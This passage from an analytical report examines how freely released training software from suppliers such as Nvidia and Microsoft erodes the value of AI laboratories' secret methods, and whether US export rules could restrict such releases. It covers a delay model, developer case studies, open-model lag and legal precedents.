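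As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Training it to match GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests costs $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019, a 600-fold reduction. Byrnes suggests a possible breakdown of this reduction into factors, which the last column of the table converts into shares of the total on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share of the total |
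|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 25% |
| Better use of hardware | 2.5× | 14% |
| Better data | 8× | 33% |

Suppliers are mainly responsible for the hardware and its use, which together make up 42% of the saving. These figures are guesses by someone who says he is no expert, and they concern a very small model. But nanochat's methods and data are all public, so outsiders obtained the whole saving over seven years, including the part from better data, without using any laboratory's secrets.

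Byrnes also suspects that some estimates of algorithmic progress double-count the kind of work suppliers do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithms improve about fourfold a year. Suppose a laboratory buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. Their work looks like a 1.5-fold gain, but it only restores the earlier rate. Anyone who multiplies that gain by the growth in chips counts it twice.

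### A simple model of the delay

The following model is a rough illustration and comes from none of these studies. Suppose the cost of reaching some capability falls by a factor *g* each year for a laboratory that has every method. A share *s* of this gain, measured in logarithms, reaches everyone at once. The rest leaks to followers, or they rediscover it, after *L* years. If the cost starts at C, then after *t* years it is

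laboratory: C × g^(−t)

follower: C × g^(−st) × g^(−(1−s)(t−L)) = C × g^(−t) × g^((1−s)L)

The follower always pays *g*^((1 − *s*)*L*) times as much as the laboratory. Since costs fall by a factor of *g* each year, a follower with a fixed budget has to wait (1 − *s*)*L* years longer than it would if all methods were public. The table assumes that secrets last one year.

| Share that reaches everyone at once | Delay | Follower's cost if costs fall 3× a year | Follower's cost if costs fall 10× a year |
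|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 3× the laboratory's | 10× the laboratory's |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 1.7× | 3.2× |
| 0.8 | 2.4 months | 1.2× | 1.6× |

The delay depends on *s* and *L*, which are both uncertain, but not on *g*, for which estimates differ widely. Byrnes's figures for nanochat would put *s*, the suppliers' share, at 0.42, for a delay of 7 months. Another rough estimate compares yearly rates. Chips' performance per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year, according to Barnett. If other methods bring a further threefold improvement, hardware accounts for 19% of the yearly gain, and if they bring tenfold, 10%. The delay is then 10 or 11 months, though counting any software from suppliers would shorten it.

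On these numbers, suppliers reduce the value of secrecy but do not eliminate it. The share could be much higher if it also counted publications by open-weight developers and universities. Suppliers also shorten *L* when they add rediscovered methods to their libraries.

### What the model leaves out

Some secrets may never leak. If 20% of the yearly gain stays secret for good and the rest is public immediately, a follower's costs fall at only 80% of the full rate on a logarithmic scale, so a four-year wait becomes five years. That 12-month delay compares with 2.4 months if the same 20% leaked after a year. For a follower who would have waited eight years, the permanent secret adds 24 months. Few secrets will last that long, because they lose their value when someone publishes a better method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others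 possibly for years.

The delay also depends on scale, because some methods save more compute in larger training runs. If researchers had kept the Transformer secret, a developer with a tiny budget would have needed about 8 times as much compute to make up for it, and a frontier laboratory in 2023 about 350 times. Secrecy about a method like this would hold back a large rival much more than a small group. Followers with a fixed budget also miss any progress that comes from scaling up. If half of a threefold yearly efficiency gain (measured in logarithms) depends on larger runs, such a follower's efficiency improves only 1.7-fold a year, and a permanent secret worth a factor of three delays it by two years instead of one.

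How much a follower loses by lacking a method also depends on which other methods it has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested improvements separately and then combined them. The combined gain was 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold. A follower that already has most of the public methods may therefore lose less by lacking another than tests of that method alone suggest. It can lose more when methods work only together. For example, a reinforcement learning technique may need a strong base model, suitable tasks and the right settings. If those three leak after 6, 12 and 24 months, the follower has to wait 24 months to use the technique.

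### Is secrecy decisive, or futile?

In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the strongest case that secrecy is decisive. He expects algorithmic secrets to help China as much as a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger, which would make protecting them more important than export controls on chips. He writes that laboratories published nearly everything until a few years earlier, so open models were quite good. Now that the leading laboratories have stopped publishing their methods, he expects a few American companies to pull far ahead unless their secrets leak.

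Aschenbrenner assumes that efficiency improves by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold. At that rate, a tenfold advantage requires a two-year lead and a hundredfold advantage requires a four-year lead. In the simple model, suppliers spread 42% of the gain, so secrets would have to last 3.4 years for a tenfold advantage. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, they would have to last 1.7 years. Aschenbrenner's tenfold advantage is therefore possible if progress is fast and security is good, but his hundredfold advantage would require secrets to last twice as long.

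Events since 2024 have counted against the forecast. Aschenbrenner named reinforcement learning as a likely source of the next big breakthrough, and OpenAI's o1 soon proved him right, but other developers released reasoning models within months. That doesn't entirely refute his argument, since he also warned that the laboratories' security was poor, and outsiders cannot easily tell a leak from a rediscovery. However, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer, and better security would not have done much to prevent that.

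Aschenbrenner argues that secrecy can work, citing trading firms, which protect strategies that an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour. But a trading firm's suppliers don't profit from publishing similar strategies, and its rivals rarely give theirs away. He also thinks that only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the details of a breakthrough. This may be true of a data recipe, but it is less likely for a method that engineers have to build into the whole training system.

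The opposite view is that secrecy is futile. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, says he assumes, without giving evidence, that China already downloads all American AI research and code every night. If so, *L* and the delay are both practically zero. The better argument for futility is that methods are easy to rediscover, and Barnett concludes from his data that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states. But his catalogue contains only published methods, so it can't show how hard it is to rediscover the ones that laboratories have kept secret.

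Secrecy can also be worthwhile even if it is brief. If secrets last only six months and suppliers spread 42% of the gain, the delay is still about three and a half months. The first two of RAND's security levels seem reasonable for a delay of that length, because they are inexpensive and companies need most of the measures anyway. Level 5 is harder to justify for a method that a chip maker may publish next year. Aschenbrenner argues that a laboratory that keeps its secrets and works at 90% of its former speed is better off than one that loses them all. That holds only if the methods would not have spread some other way, and the argument is stronger for data recipes and failed experiments than for kernels.

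## What free tools do for developers with little compute

The follower in the delay calculation could be a company with thousands of chips or a student with one. Both can download Megatron-LM for free, but the student can't use a method for dividing a model among 3,000 chips. What a developer gains from free tools depends on what else it lacks, whether chips, engineers, data or a model to start from.

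### GPT-2, GPT-3 and the Megatron code

In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 for several months in case people misused it. *The artefacts of intelligence* (Shevlane, 2023), a doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, studies this decision and OpenAI's later restrictions on GPT-3. One interviewee, a Brown University graduate student called Aaron who had replicated GPT-2, said a high school student could do the same with Nvidia's Megatron code and enough money.

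He knew the task well, but his own replication did not test this claim, because he had used Google's TPUs and Nvidia wrote Megatron-LM for its own chips. *OpenGPT-2*, the account of the work by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown, points out that delaying a release protects nobody unless the model is hard to replicate. Another student's account, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, reports about 200 hours of work and €600–800 of cloud spending. OpenAI's original run would have cost about $43,000 at list prices, so the student presumably got most of the training chips for free. Google lent TPUs to researchers at the time, apparently to test and advertise them.

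For GPT-2, the claim now looks too cautious. OpenAI trained the model on 32 TPU chips for a week. In January 2026, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project matched it in 3.04 hours on one machine with eight H100s (quoted in Willison, 2026). In early March, switching to ClimbMix, a free dataset from Nvidia, helped bring the time down from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. A high school student could afford that, and wouldn't need Megatron-LM, because the model fits on a single chip.

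The evidence for larger models comes mostly from Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, in which Ben Cottier studied GPT-3 and eight similar models. OpenAI had not released the software that trained GPT-3, but Nvidia filled much of that gap within a year with the 2021 version of Megatron-LM. Cottier found that Megatron code made up a significant part of the software behind Meta's OPT-175B, AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1-Jumbo, the open model BLOOM and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B. All but OPT-175B also used DeepSpeed. He concluded, by the same logic, that the high school claim held for GPT-3 too.

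Cottier's own case studies cast doubt on how much free tools help developers with little compute. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, tried to replicate GPT-3 using two free libraries, Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, but stopped at 20 billion parameters because it could not get enough chips. CoreWeave, a cloud company that wanted to test its hardware, provided even those chips for free. BLOOM reached GPT-3's size because French research agencies paid €3 million for computing time. Cottier estimates that chips made up 87% of the combined cost of chips and salaries for such models, and he found no successful team of fewer than ten people, with BLOOM as a possible exception. Sid Black, one of GPT-NeoX's main developers, called Megatron-LM "really fast" but found both libraries frustrating to use and extend.

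Meta released OPT-175B 23 months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Cottier estimates that the chips for its final training run cost $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3, and that its core team had 11 people, compared with 25 for GPT-3. Newer chips account for part of the saving, and Meta also knew in advance that the approach would work. Cottier ranks free training tools third among the things that sped up the spread of these models, after publicity about what GPT-3 could do and donated computing time. That ranking seems about right for the period, because free code saved the teams months of work but someone still had to pay for the chips.

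### A well-funded follower

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2.5, has far less compute than OpenAI but still a large amount. Epoch AI estimates that training K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost about $9.2 million at the earlier illustrative rates. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks.

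A company like this can write its own training software, as DeepSeek did. If its first version would reach 25% utilisation and a free library reaches 35%, using the library cuts the cost of the run from $12.9 million to $9.2 million and saves some months of engineering. The company could still have trained the model without it. Meta and AI21 Labs used Megatron code although neither was short of money or engineers.

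### National and academic projects

Universities and public laboratories often have access to a supercomputer but few people who know how to run large training jobs, so free libraries suit them well. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), an academic project that trains small reference models for comparing datasets, used Megatron-LM in Nvidia's ready-made containers. On hundreds of H100s, it measured 320–395 teraFLOP/s per chip, or 32–40% of the 16-bit peak, with a lower figure only for its smallest model. Nvidia's documentation gives 41% for the smallest model in its own tests. The project therefore got most of the performance Nvidia advertises without building its own training system.

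Other projects use even less of their chips' capacity. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a European model that took about 250,000 chip-hours on up to 512 A100s, at an estimated cost of €500,000. Utilisation averaged about 21% over the 23 days of pretraining but reached 31% in the best stretches. Running at 31% throughout would have cut pretraining from 235,000 chip-hours to about 159,000 and saved roughly €150,000. A project of this size may benefit more from an engineer who knows the existing software than from further improvements to it.

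The largest public projects are limited by chips. *Apertus* (2025) reports that training Switzerland's open model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations and around 6 million chip-hours, not counting failures and downtime. The developers estimate that the same run would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips once everything is set up. That comes to 8.8 million chip-hours, so interruptions and other overheads would account for about a third of the total. Few countries have a public machine they can dedicate to one model for three months.

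Training Apertus also took slightly more operations than Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5, yet Apertus is a far weaker model. K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, was trained on a different data mixture and went through much more reinforcement learning. A parallel training library doesn't provide any of these. The gap fits the earlier conclusion that laboratories can protect data recipes and training know-how better than kernels.

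### A small company

Few small companies can pay for pretraining, so they usually start from a model that someone else has released. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes how Locai Labs, a small British company, adapted Nvidia's open Nemotron 3 Super to British culture and the Welsh language on one machine with eight H200 chips. Training all 120 billion of the model's parameters, at the usual 16 bytes each, would need 1.9 terabytes of memory, but the machine has about 1.1 terabytes.

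Locai Labs used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each of the model's matrices W unchanged and learns a small correction to it:

new matrix = W + BA

B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. Drayson used a rank of 16, which gives B 16 columns and A 16 rows, so together they contain only 131,072 numbers, 0.8% as many as W. Training needs the optimiser's averages and the 32-bit master copies only for B and A, which removes most of the 16 bytes per parameter. The company also used expert parallelism and PyTorch's version of ZeRO to spread the model over the eight chips.

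Nvidia supplied data as well as software. Of the 712 million tokens in the training mixture, 91% came directly from datasets Nvidia had published, and another 5% were its instruction data translated into Welsh. Accuracy on 50 easy science questions in Welsh rose from 54% to 72%, which is only nine more correct answers. On a broader Welsh test with 400 questions, it rose from 56% to 61%. The adapted model also completed 29 of 55 command-line tasks, up from 24.

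With more money, a company can change more of the model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model for Indian languages built through continued pretraining, with 974 billion tokens in the main phase, followed by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developers used Nvidia's Megatron-Bridge for the first two stages and NeMo-RL for the last. Their recorded chip-hours total about 53,000, including only 763 for reinforcement learning. That total would cost about $106,000 at $2 per chip-hour, but it leaves out tests, discarded runs and data translation.

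| Project | Starting point | Chip-hours recorded |
|---|---|---|
| *Apertus* | Nothing | about 6 million |
| *EngGPT2* | Nothing | about 250,000 |
| *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* | An existing model | about 53,000 |
| nanochat, January 2026 | Nothing (matches GPT-2) | 24 |

For a company with $100,000, free weights are worth much more than free training software. A library that doubles utilisation lets it do as much training as $200,000 would otherwise buy. Downloading a model such as Kimi K2.5 gives it the result of a training run that would cost about 90 times its budget, not counting the earlier research. However, the company depends on what others choose to release. Alibaba, for example, publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models but sells Qwen3-Max only as an online service.

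### An individual with one machine

The first problem for an individual developer is memory. A consumer graphics card may have 24 GB, but training a model with 8 billion parameters takes 128 GB, not counting activations. Free software gets around this limit in several ways.

Offloading keeps the optimiser's data in the computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper and easier to expand than the chip's own. Microsoft added it to DeepSpeed as an extension of ZeRO, and used it to train a model with 13 billion parameters on a single V100. The computer's main processor updates the parameters and sends them back to the chip. For an 8-billion-parameter model, each step moves 16 GB of gradients off the chip and 16 GB of parameters back onto it, which takes about 1.3 seconds at 25 GB per second. The delay is tolerable if each step processes enough text.

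Low-precision fine-tuning combines LoRA with a compressed model. In QLoRA, which researchers at the University of Washington published in 2023, the frozen matrices take up 4 bits per parameter while the small corrections stay in 16 bits. The researchers used it to fine-tune a model with 65 billion parameters on one chip with 48 GB of memory. Storing the matrices in 4 bits reduces memory use but not the amount of arithmetic, because the software converts the numbers back to 16 bits before multiplying. The method therefore works on chips without 4-bit circuits.

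The table gives approximate memory needs, excluding activations, for a model with 8 billion parameters if the LoRA corrections amount to 0.5% of the parameters.

| Method | Memory on the chip | Ordinary memory |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 128 GB | none |
| Full training with offloading | 16 GB | 112 GB |
| LoRA on a 16-bit model | 17 GB | none |
| LoRA on a 4-bit model | 5 GB | none |
| Running the finished model in 4 bits | 4 GB | none |

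Programs such as llama.cpp run compressed models on laptops and desktop computers. The computer has to read every active parameter to produce each token, so memory speed usually limits how fast the model runs. A laptop that reads 100 GB per second can produce at most about 6 tokens per second from an 8-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter, or about 25 at 4 bits. The compressed version is usually slightly less accurate.

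All of these methods save memory, but pretraining a large model also requires a lot of arithmetic. At 35% utilisation, a machine with eight H100s would take about 37 years to perform DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ pretraining operations. Individuals also cannot run the strongest open models at home. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, which take up 500 GB even at 4 bits each, so running it requires buying or renting a server like Locai Labs'.

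### Developers who cannot buy the newest chips

Many free methods are designed for particular hardware. NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, reaches full speed only on Blackwell or later chips. Expert parallelism works much better when fast links connect dozens of chips. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, so a Chinese developer can download Nvidia's code but may be unable to buy the chips it runs best on. By the earlier calculation, a developer limited to H100s would need more than three times as many chip-hours to pretrain DeepSeek-V3 as a developer with GB300s using the same free software.

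Chip makers other than Nvidia have good reason to adapt its libraries. AMD maintains a version of Megatron-LM for its own chips. The developers of Poro, a Finnish model with 34 billion parameters, trained it on 512 AMD chips in Finland's LUMI supercomputer, using an adapted copy of the combined Megatron and DeepSpeed code. Huawei offers MindSpeed, an add-on that lets developers keep using Megatron-LM's methods on its Ascend chips. These ports take a lot of work because engineers have to replace the underlying kernels and communication library, but the supplier does this once so that its customers don't have to.

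Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% utilisation. Its earlier attempt at a GPT-3-sized model, PanGu-α, was undertrained. The 30% is Huawei's own figure, and its engineers know the chips better than any customer does. Utilisation also doesn't measure speed, which depends on the chip's peak performance as well. Still, the result suggests that the method of dividing work among chips carries over to other hardware, even if the code that runs on each chip does not.

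Export controls therefore limit what developers gain from free methods more than secrecy about the methods would. But the controls have much less effect on a developer who only wants to adapt a downloaded model, because one machine is enough for that.

### Why the lag of open models doesn't measure free tools

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers took the open model with the highest ECI score and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. They resampled the benchmark scores and counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. This test is generous to open models, and the lag rises to six months if the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher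 than the closed model's. A similar analysis for January 2023 to October 2025 gave a lag of three months, so the gap seems to have widened slightly.

The true lag is probably longer than four months. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimise more aggressively for public ones. Closed laboratories also don't release all their best models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the lag nearly eight months. Some of that difference may arise because the companies that host open models for private tests run them in a degraded form. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reading furniture assembly photos.

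Open and closed developers can use many of the same free tools, so a short lag between them is not evidence that the tools help small developers catch up. Suppose an open developer is four months behind a closed laboratory when a new library cuts the cost of every training run by 30%. Both reach the next capability two months earlier than they would have, and the lag is still four months.

The lag also depends on things other than training software. Open developers may train on the output of closed models, learn methods from papers and former employees, or decide to keep their best model closed. If a laboratory delays a release for safety reasons, the lag gets shorter even if nobody has caught up. The leading open developers are also well-funded companies that could have managed with their own software. Nobody seems to have compared similar developers with and without free tools, which would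 be necessary to isolate the tools' effect.

The lag measures how long people without a training cluster have to wait for weights they can download. According to Cottier, each developer had to train its own GPT-3-class model until the release of OPT-175B made downloading the main way to get one. Since then, access for developers with little compute has depended largely on the decisions of a few companies. If one of those companies reaches a dangerous capability and publishes the weights, everyone who can afford to run the model gets the capability at once, even if the other laboratories have kept their training methods secret. Free tools help developers with little compute mainly by making the publishers' training runs cheaper and by helping users adapt and run the published models.

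### Who gains more from the same tools

*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) introduced the distinction between the access effect and the performance effect for methods that need less training data. Pilz and colleagues applied it to compute. Free tools have both effects, and the largest chip buyers clearly save the most money. If a method cuts costs by 30%, a laboratory that spends $1 billion saves $300 million, and a company that spends $100,000 saves $30,000. Each can instead do 1.43 times as much training on the same budget. If performance rises by the same amount with every doubling of compute, as it roughly does on some measures, both gain equally in performance.

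Small developers probably gain proportionally more from free tools, because frontier laboratories already have good software of their own. Suppose free libraries raise a university's utilisation from 20% to 40% and a frontier laboratory's from 45% to 50%. The university can then do twice as much training and the laboratory 1.11 times as much, so the gap between them shrinks by a factor of 1.8. But Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the training compute for xAI's Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ operations, is 74 times the figure for Apertus. Reducing that ratio by a factor of 1.8 would still leave it at about 41. Methods that help only on thousands of chips, such as pipeline parallelism, favour the laboratory further.

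Pilz and colleagues also expect leaders to widen their advantage by increasing their spending faster than everyone else. Where models compete directly, as in trading, even a small advantage can bring most of the reward, so a cheaper method that everyone shares may leave smaller firms no better off commercially. But free methods lower the absolute cost of reaching a dangerous capability for everyone, and for such capabilities that cost matters more than who leads.

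A leading laboratory could still reduce the harm by using its stronger model to find and fix software vulnerabilities before others use weaker models to exploit them. Pilz and colleagues think this could work in cybersecurity, but they warn that in biotechnology, attack may be so much easier than defence that even a much better model would not protect people.

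## Whether the release of methods could be restricted at the source

Even if the laboratories kept all their methods secret, developers could still download Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed and PyTorch. A government that wanted to slow the spread of AI might therefore try to make suppliers release less. No government appears to have formally proposed controls on training libraries. The closest precedents are American rules on chips, cloud computing, AI models and encryption, which matter most here because the main suppliers are American.

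### What suppliers could hold back

A supplier could publish each new method six or twelve months late. Nvidia or Microsoft could decide this alone, but other companies and universities might develop the same method in the meantime. The simple model of delay used earlier gives a rough idea of the effect. In that model, a follower's total delay is each source's share of the yearly efficiency gain, multiplied by how late the follower gets it, added up over all sources. In Steven Byrnes's breakdown for nanochat, better use of hardware made up 14% of the saving. If suppliers held all of that back for six months, the added delay would be

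0.14 × 6 months ≈ 0.8 months

The effect could be larger for big mixture-of-experts models, which, unlike nanochat, depend on libraries that connect many chips.

Suppliers could also release more of their software only in compiled form, as Nvidia does with cuDNN. This would mainly hinder developers, such as Huawei's engineers, who want to adapt the code to other hardware, though they could still work from published papers and older source code.

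Licence terms could forbid military use, use in certain countries, or training runs above a certain size. The copyright owner could add such terms only to new versions, because licences such as Apache 2.0, which DeepSpeed uses, are irrevocable for users who comply with them. Copyright protects code rather than ideas, so a competitor may write its own version of the method. To enforce the terms, the owner would have to find out what a developer was running in a private data centre and then sue, possibly in a foreign court.

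Tying a feature to particular chips is easier to enforce. NVFP4 already reaches full speed only on recent Nvidia chips, and a supplier could write other software to run only on approved hardware. Governments can then control the chips, which come from few factories and are much harder to copy than code. Developers could still smuggle or rent chips, or use older methods on older chips. But if a method needs a new chip, export controls on the chip already restrict the method, so a software lock adds little.

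### How US export rules treat published code

The Export Administration Regulations, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, govern what people may send out of the United States without a licence. According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, as of August 2026, unclassified software or technical knowledge falls outside the regulations once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. The rule also covers manuscripts, algorithms and datasets that researchers submit to a journal or open conference intending to make them public. The Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, relies on this section when it advises developers that the regulations exempt most open-source software.

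Megatron-LM and the papers that explain it therefore seem to be outside the export regulations. A library whose licence forbade passing it on would probably not count as published, so a supplier could bring its software back under the regulations by adding such a term. Even then, the regulations would require an export licence only for certain items, destinations and uses.

Section 734.7 makes exceptions for some published encryption software and for files that a machine can use directly to make a gun or its frame or receiver, so these remain subject to the regulations. A government that wanted to control training libraries could add a third exception, but it would have to define the software to cover Megatron-LM and not the mathematics libraries that engineers and scientists use for other purposes.

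Unpublished code is easier to control. If a company gives controlled source code to a foreign employee in the United States, the law treats this as an export to the employee's home country. The rule doesn't apply to compiled code, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. NSPC Batten's policy paper *Beyond Export Controls* says broader "catch-all" provisions could in theory require a licence for model-training software if the exporter knows of a potential military use. But it calls such knowledge nearly impossible to prove, and the regulation of AI software "largely unattempted".

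### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created an export category for the weights of some closed models. Even this rule excluded models whose weights anyone could download, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Commerce had used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without public notice. It had often sent such letters about chips and chip-making equipment, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*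 calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Commerce withdrew the order after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

Commerce's legal position was uncertain. As the Harvard Law Review essay argues, someone who prompts a model never sees its weights or source code, so it is doubtful that the company has exported anything. Downloading a training library, by contrast, clearly transfers software. Commerce could in principle send Nvidia a letter about an unreleased library, but it would have to do so before Nvidia published the code.

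In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim rule on cloud computing, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Suppliers and data centres must check who owns their customers. BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and had supported a bill to give it more authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore describes the rule as a significant expansion of the powers BIS claims. The rule also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

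The licence requirement applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so

12,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 16) = 750 H100s

Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 takes about 2.91 million H100-hours at the speed Nvidia measured with its free software. That is 3,880 hours on 750 chips, or a little over five months, so a customer just below the threshold could still train a model of that size. Because the threshold counts rated speed, free software that raises utilisation lets customers do more training while staying below it.

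Customers could evade the rule by hiding who owns them, dividing their work among unconnected data centres, or using chips made in China. The rule makes the first two methods harder because it covers indirect ownership and linked data centres.

### The encryption cases of the 1990s

In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software much like a weapon and required a licence to post the source code online. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued for the right to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A panel of federal appeal judges ruled that his source code was expressive enough to be protected by the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the government settled before the full court ruled and allowed Bernstein to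 post his work.

The panel's opinion therefore has no legal force, though other courts have often cited it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code. That court did not rule out all controls, but the government would have to show that the harm was real and that its restriction would reduce it.

By then the government was relaxing the rules anyway. In October 2000 it extended an exemption for open-source encryption code to free programs compiled from that code, according to the Federal Register (2000). Publicly available encryption source code is now outside the regulations, and its publishers have to notify the government only if the cryptography is non-standard. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* bases the controls on the software's "functional capacity" to encrypt, and the government has never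 accepted that it controls the software because of the ideas it contains. The government could make the same argument about kernels that speed up training.

The precedent protects training libraries better than it protects model weights. Engineers write, read and discuss Megatron-LM, as cryptographers did with Snuffle, but nobody writes or reads billions of weights. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a Lawfare article by legal scholars, calls the free-speech objection to restrictions on weights "quite weak". Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks the question is open but wants free-speech protections in any licensing system. A court might therefore allow a licence requirement for a finished model but reject one for the library that trained it. Compiled kernels are a harder case, because they run on a chip but communicate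 little to a reader.

The comparison with encryption fails in other ways. A leaked encryption program runs immediately on an ordinary computer, so controls on code were the government's only practical tool. Training a frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips as well as code, and a government can control chips without restricting anything people write. A court might also see a stronger public interest in preventing help with biological weapons than in keeping foreigners from communicating privately. But the government would have to show that withholding a software library prevented such harm, and good substitutes would make that difficult.

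### What governments and companies have said

The debate in Washington concerns models and chips. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, issued ten days before Commerce's letter to Anthropic, stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a bill introduced in November would require developers to let the National Security Agency examine powerful models and information about their training before release. It would not restrict free training software. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in Congress for stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill.

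Some US officials suggested export controls on Chinese open models, according to Tech Policy Press, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". In September, however, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). If the government wants foreigners to build on American models, it has little reason to withhold the tools they need.

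Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta would probably oppose controls on their own training libraries at least as strongly.

### The case for restriction, premise by premise

The argument for restricting suppliers is based on the access effect of free methods. It also assumes that a few American companies control the supply of these methods and would comply with limits, that followers could not get equivalents elsewhere, that withholding new releases would matter even though older code is already available, and that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks.

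It is doubtful that suppliers would comply with a voluntary restriction, because they earn money when customers train more. If Nvidia delayed a method, AMD could win customers by publishing a similar one. An agreement among chip makers to delay together might break competition law. Toner told the Senate in April 2026 that AI companies' lawyers already advise them to limit cooperation on security because of competition law, and asked the Justice Department to clarify the rules. A legal requirement would bind all American suppliers but leave their foreign competitors free to publish.

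Foreign developers can already supply many substitutes for methods the United States might withhold. DeepSeek published a library for expert parallelism that Nvidia then adopted, and Chinese universities have improved Nvidia's 4-bit recipe. Lawfare notes that the Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 for anyone to download the day after Commerce restricted Anthropic's models. Z.ai must have prepared that release beforehand, so its timing does not show how quickly anyone can replace something the United States withholds.

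Toner's testimony also suggests that free software is only one of several ways Chinese developers keep pace. She cites Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models, apparently to train their own models on the answers. But she thinks this practice, called distillation, is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She also points to innovation, spying, and researchers who change employers and remember secrets from their old jobs, since an algorithmic secret may be a single sentence. Toner doesn't discuss training libraries, but a developer with several other sources of methods would lose less if one of them closed.

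Code that suppliers have already released stays available. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes the same point about published weights and argues that controls work only "at the right chokepoints". Supporters of restriction can reply that old code loses value as hardware changes and that future methods may depend even more on features of new chips, but this is mainly an argument for controlling chips. In Byrnes's breakdown, cheaper hardware accounts for 28% of the saving, so keeping new chips from a follower for two years would delay it by about 0.28 × 24 = 6.7 months. Withholding the better software for the same two years would add 3.4 months, and only if nobody published a substitute.

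Restrictions would also hinder people who pose little danger. Universities use the same libraries to train models for research, including safety research, and small companies use them to compete with the frontier laboratories. Just Security warns that export controls on open models would be porous and could disrupt innovation, and libraries are even easier to copy than large models. A licensing system could exempt approved researchers, but volunteers and foreign students might struggle to get approval.

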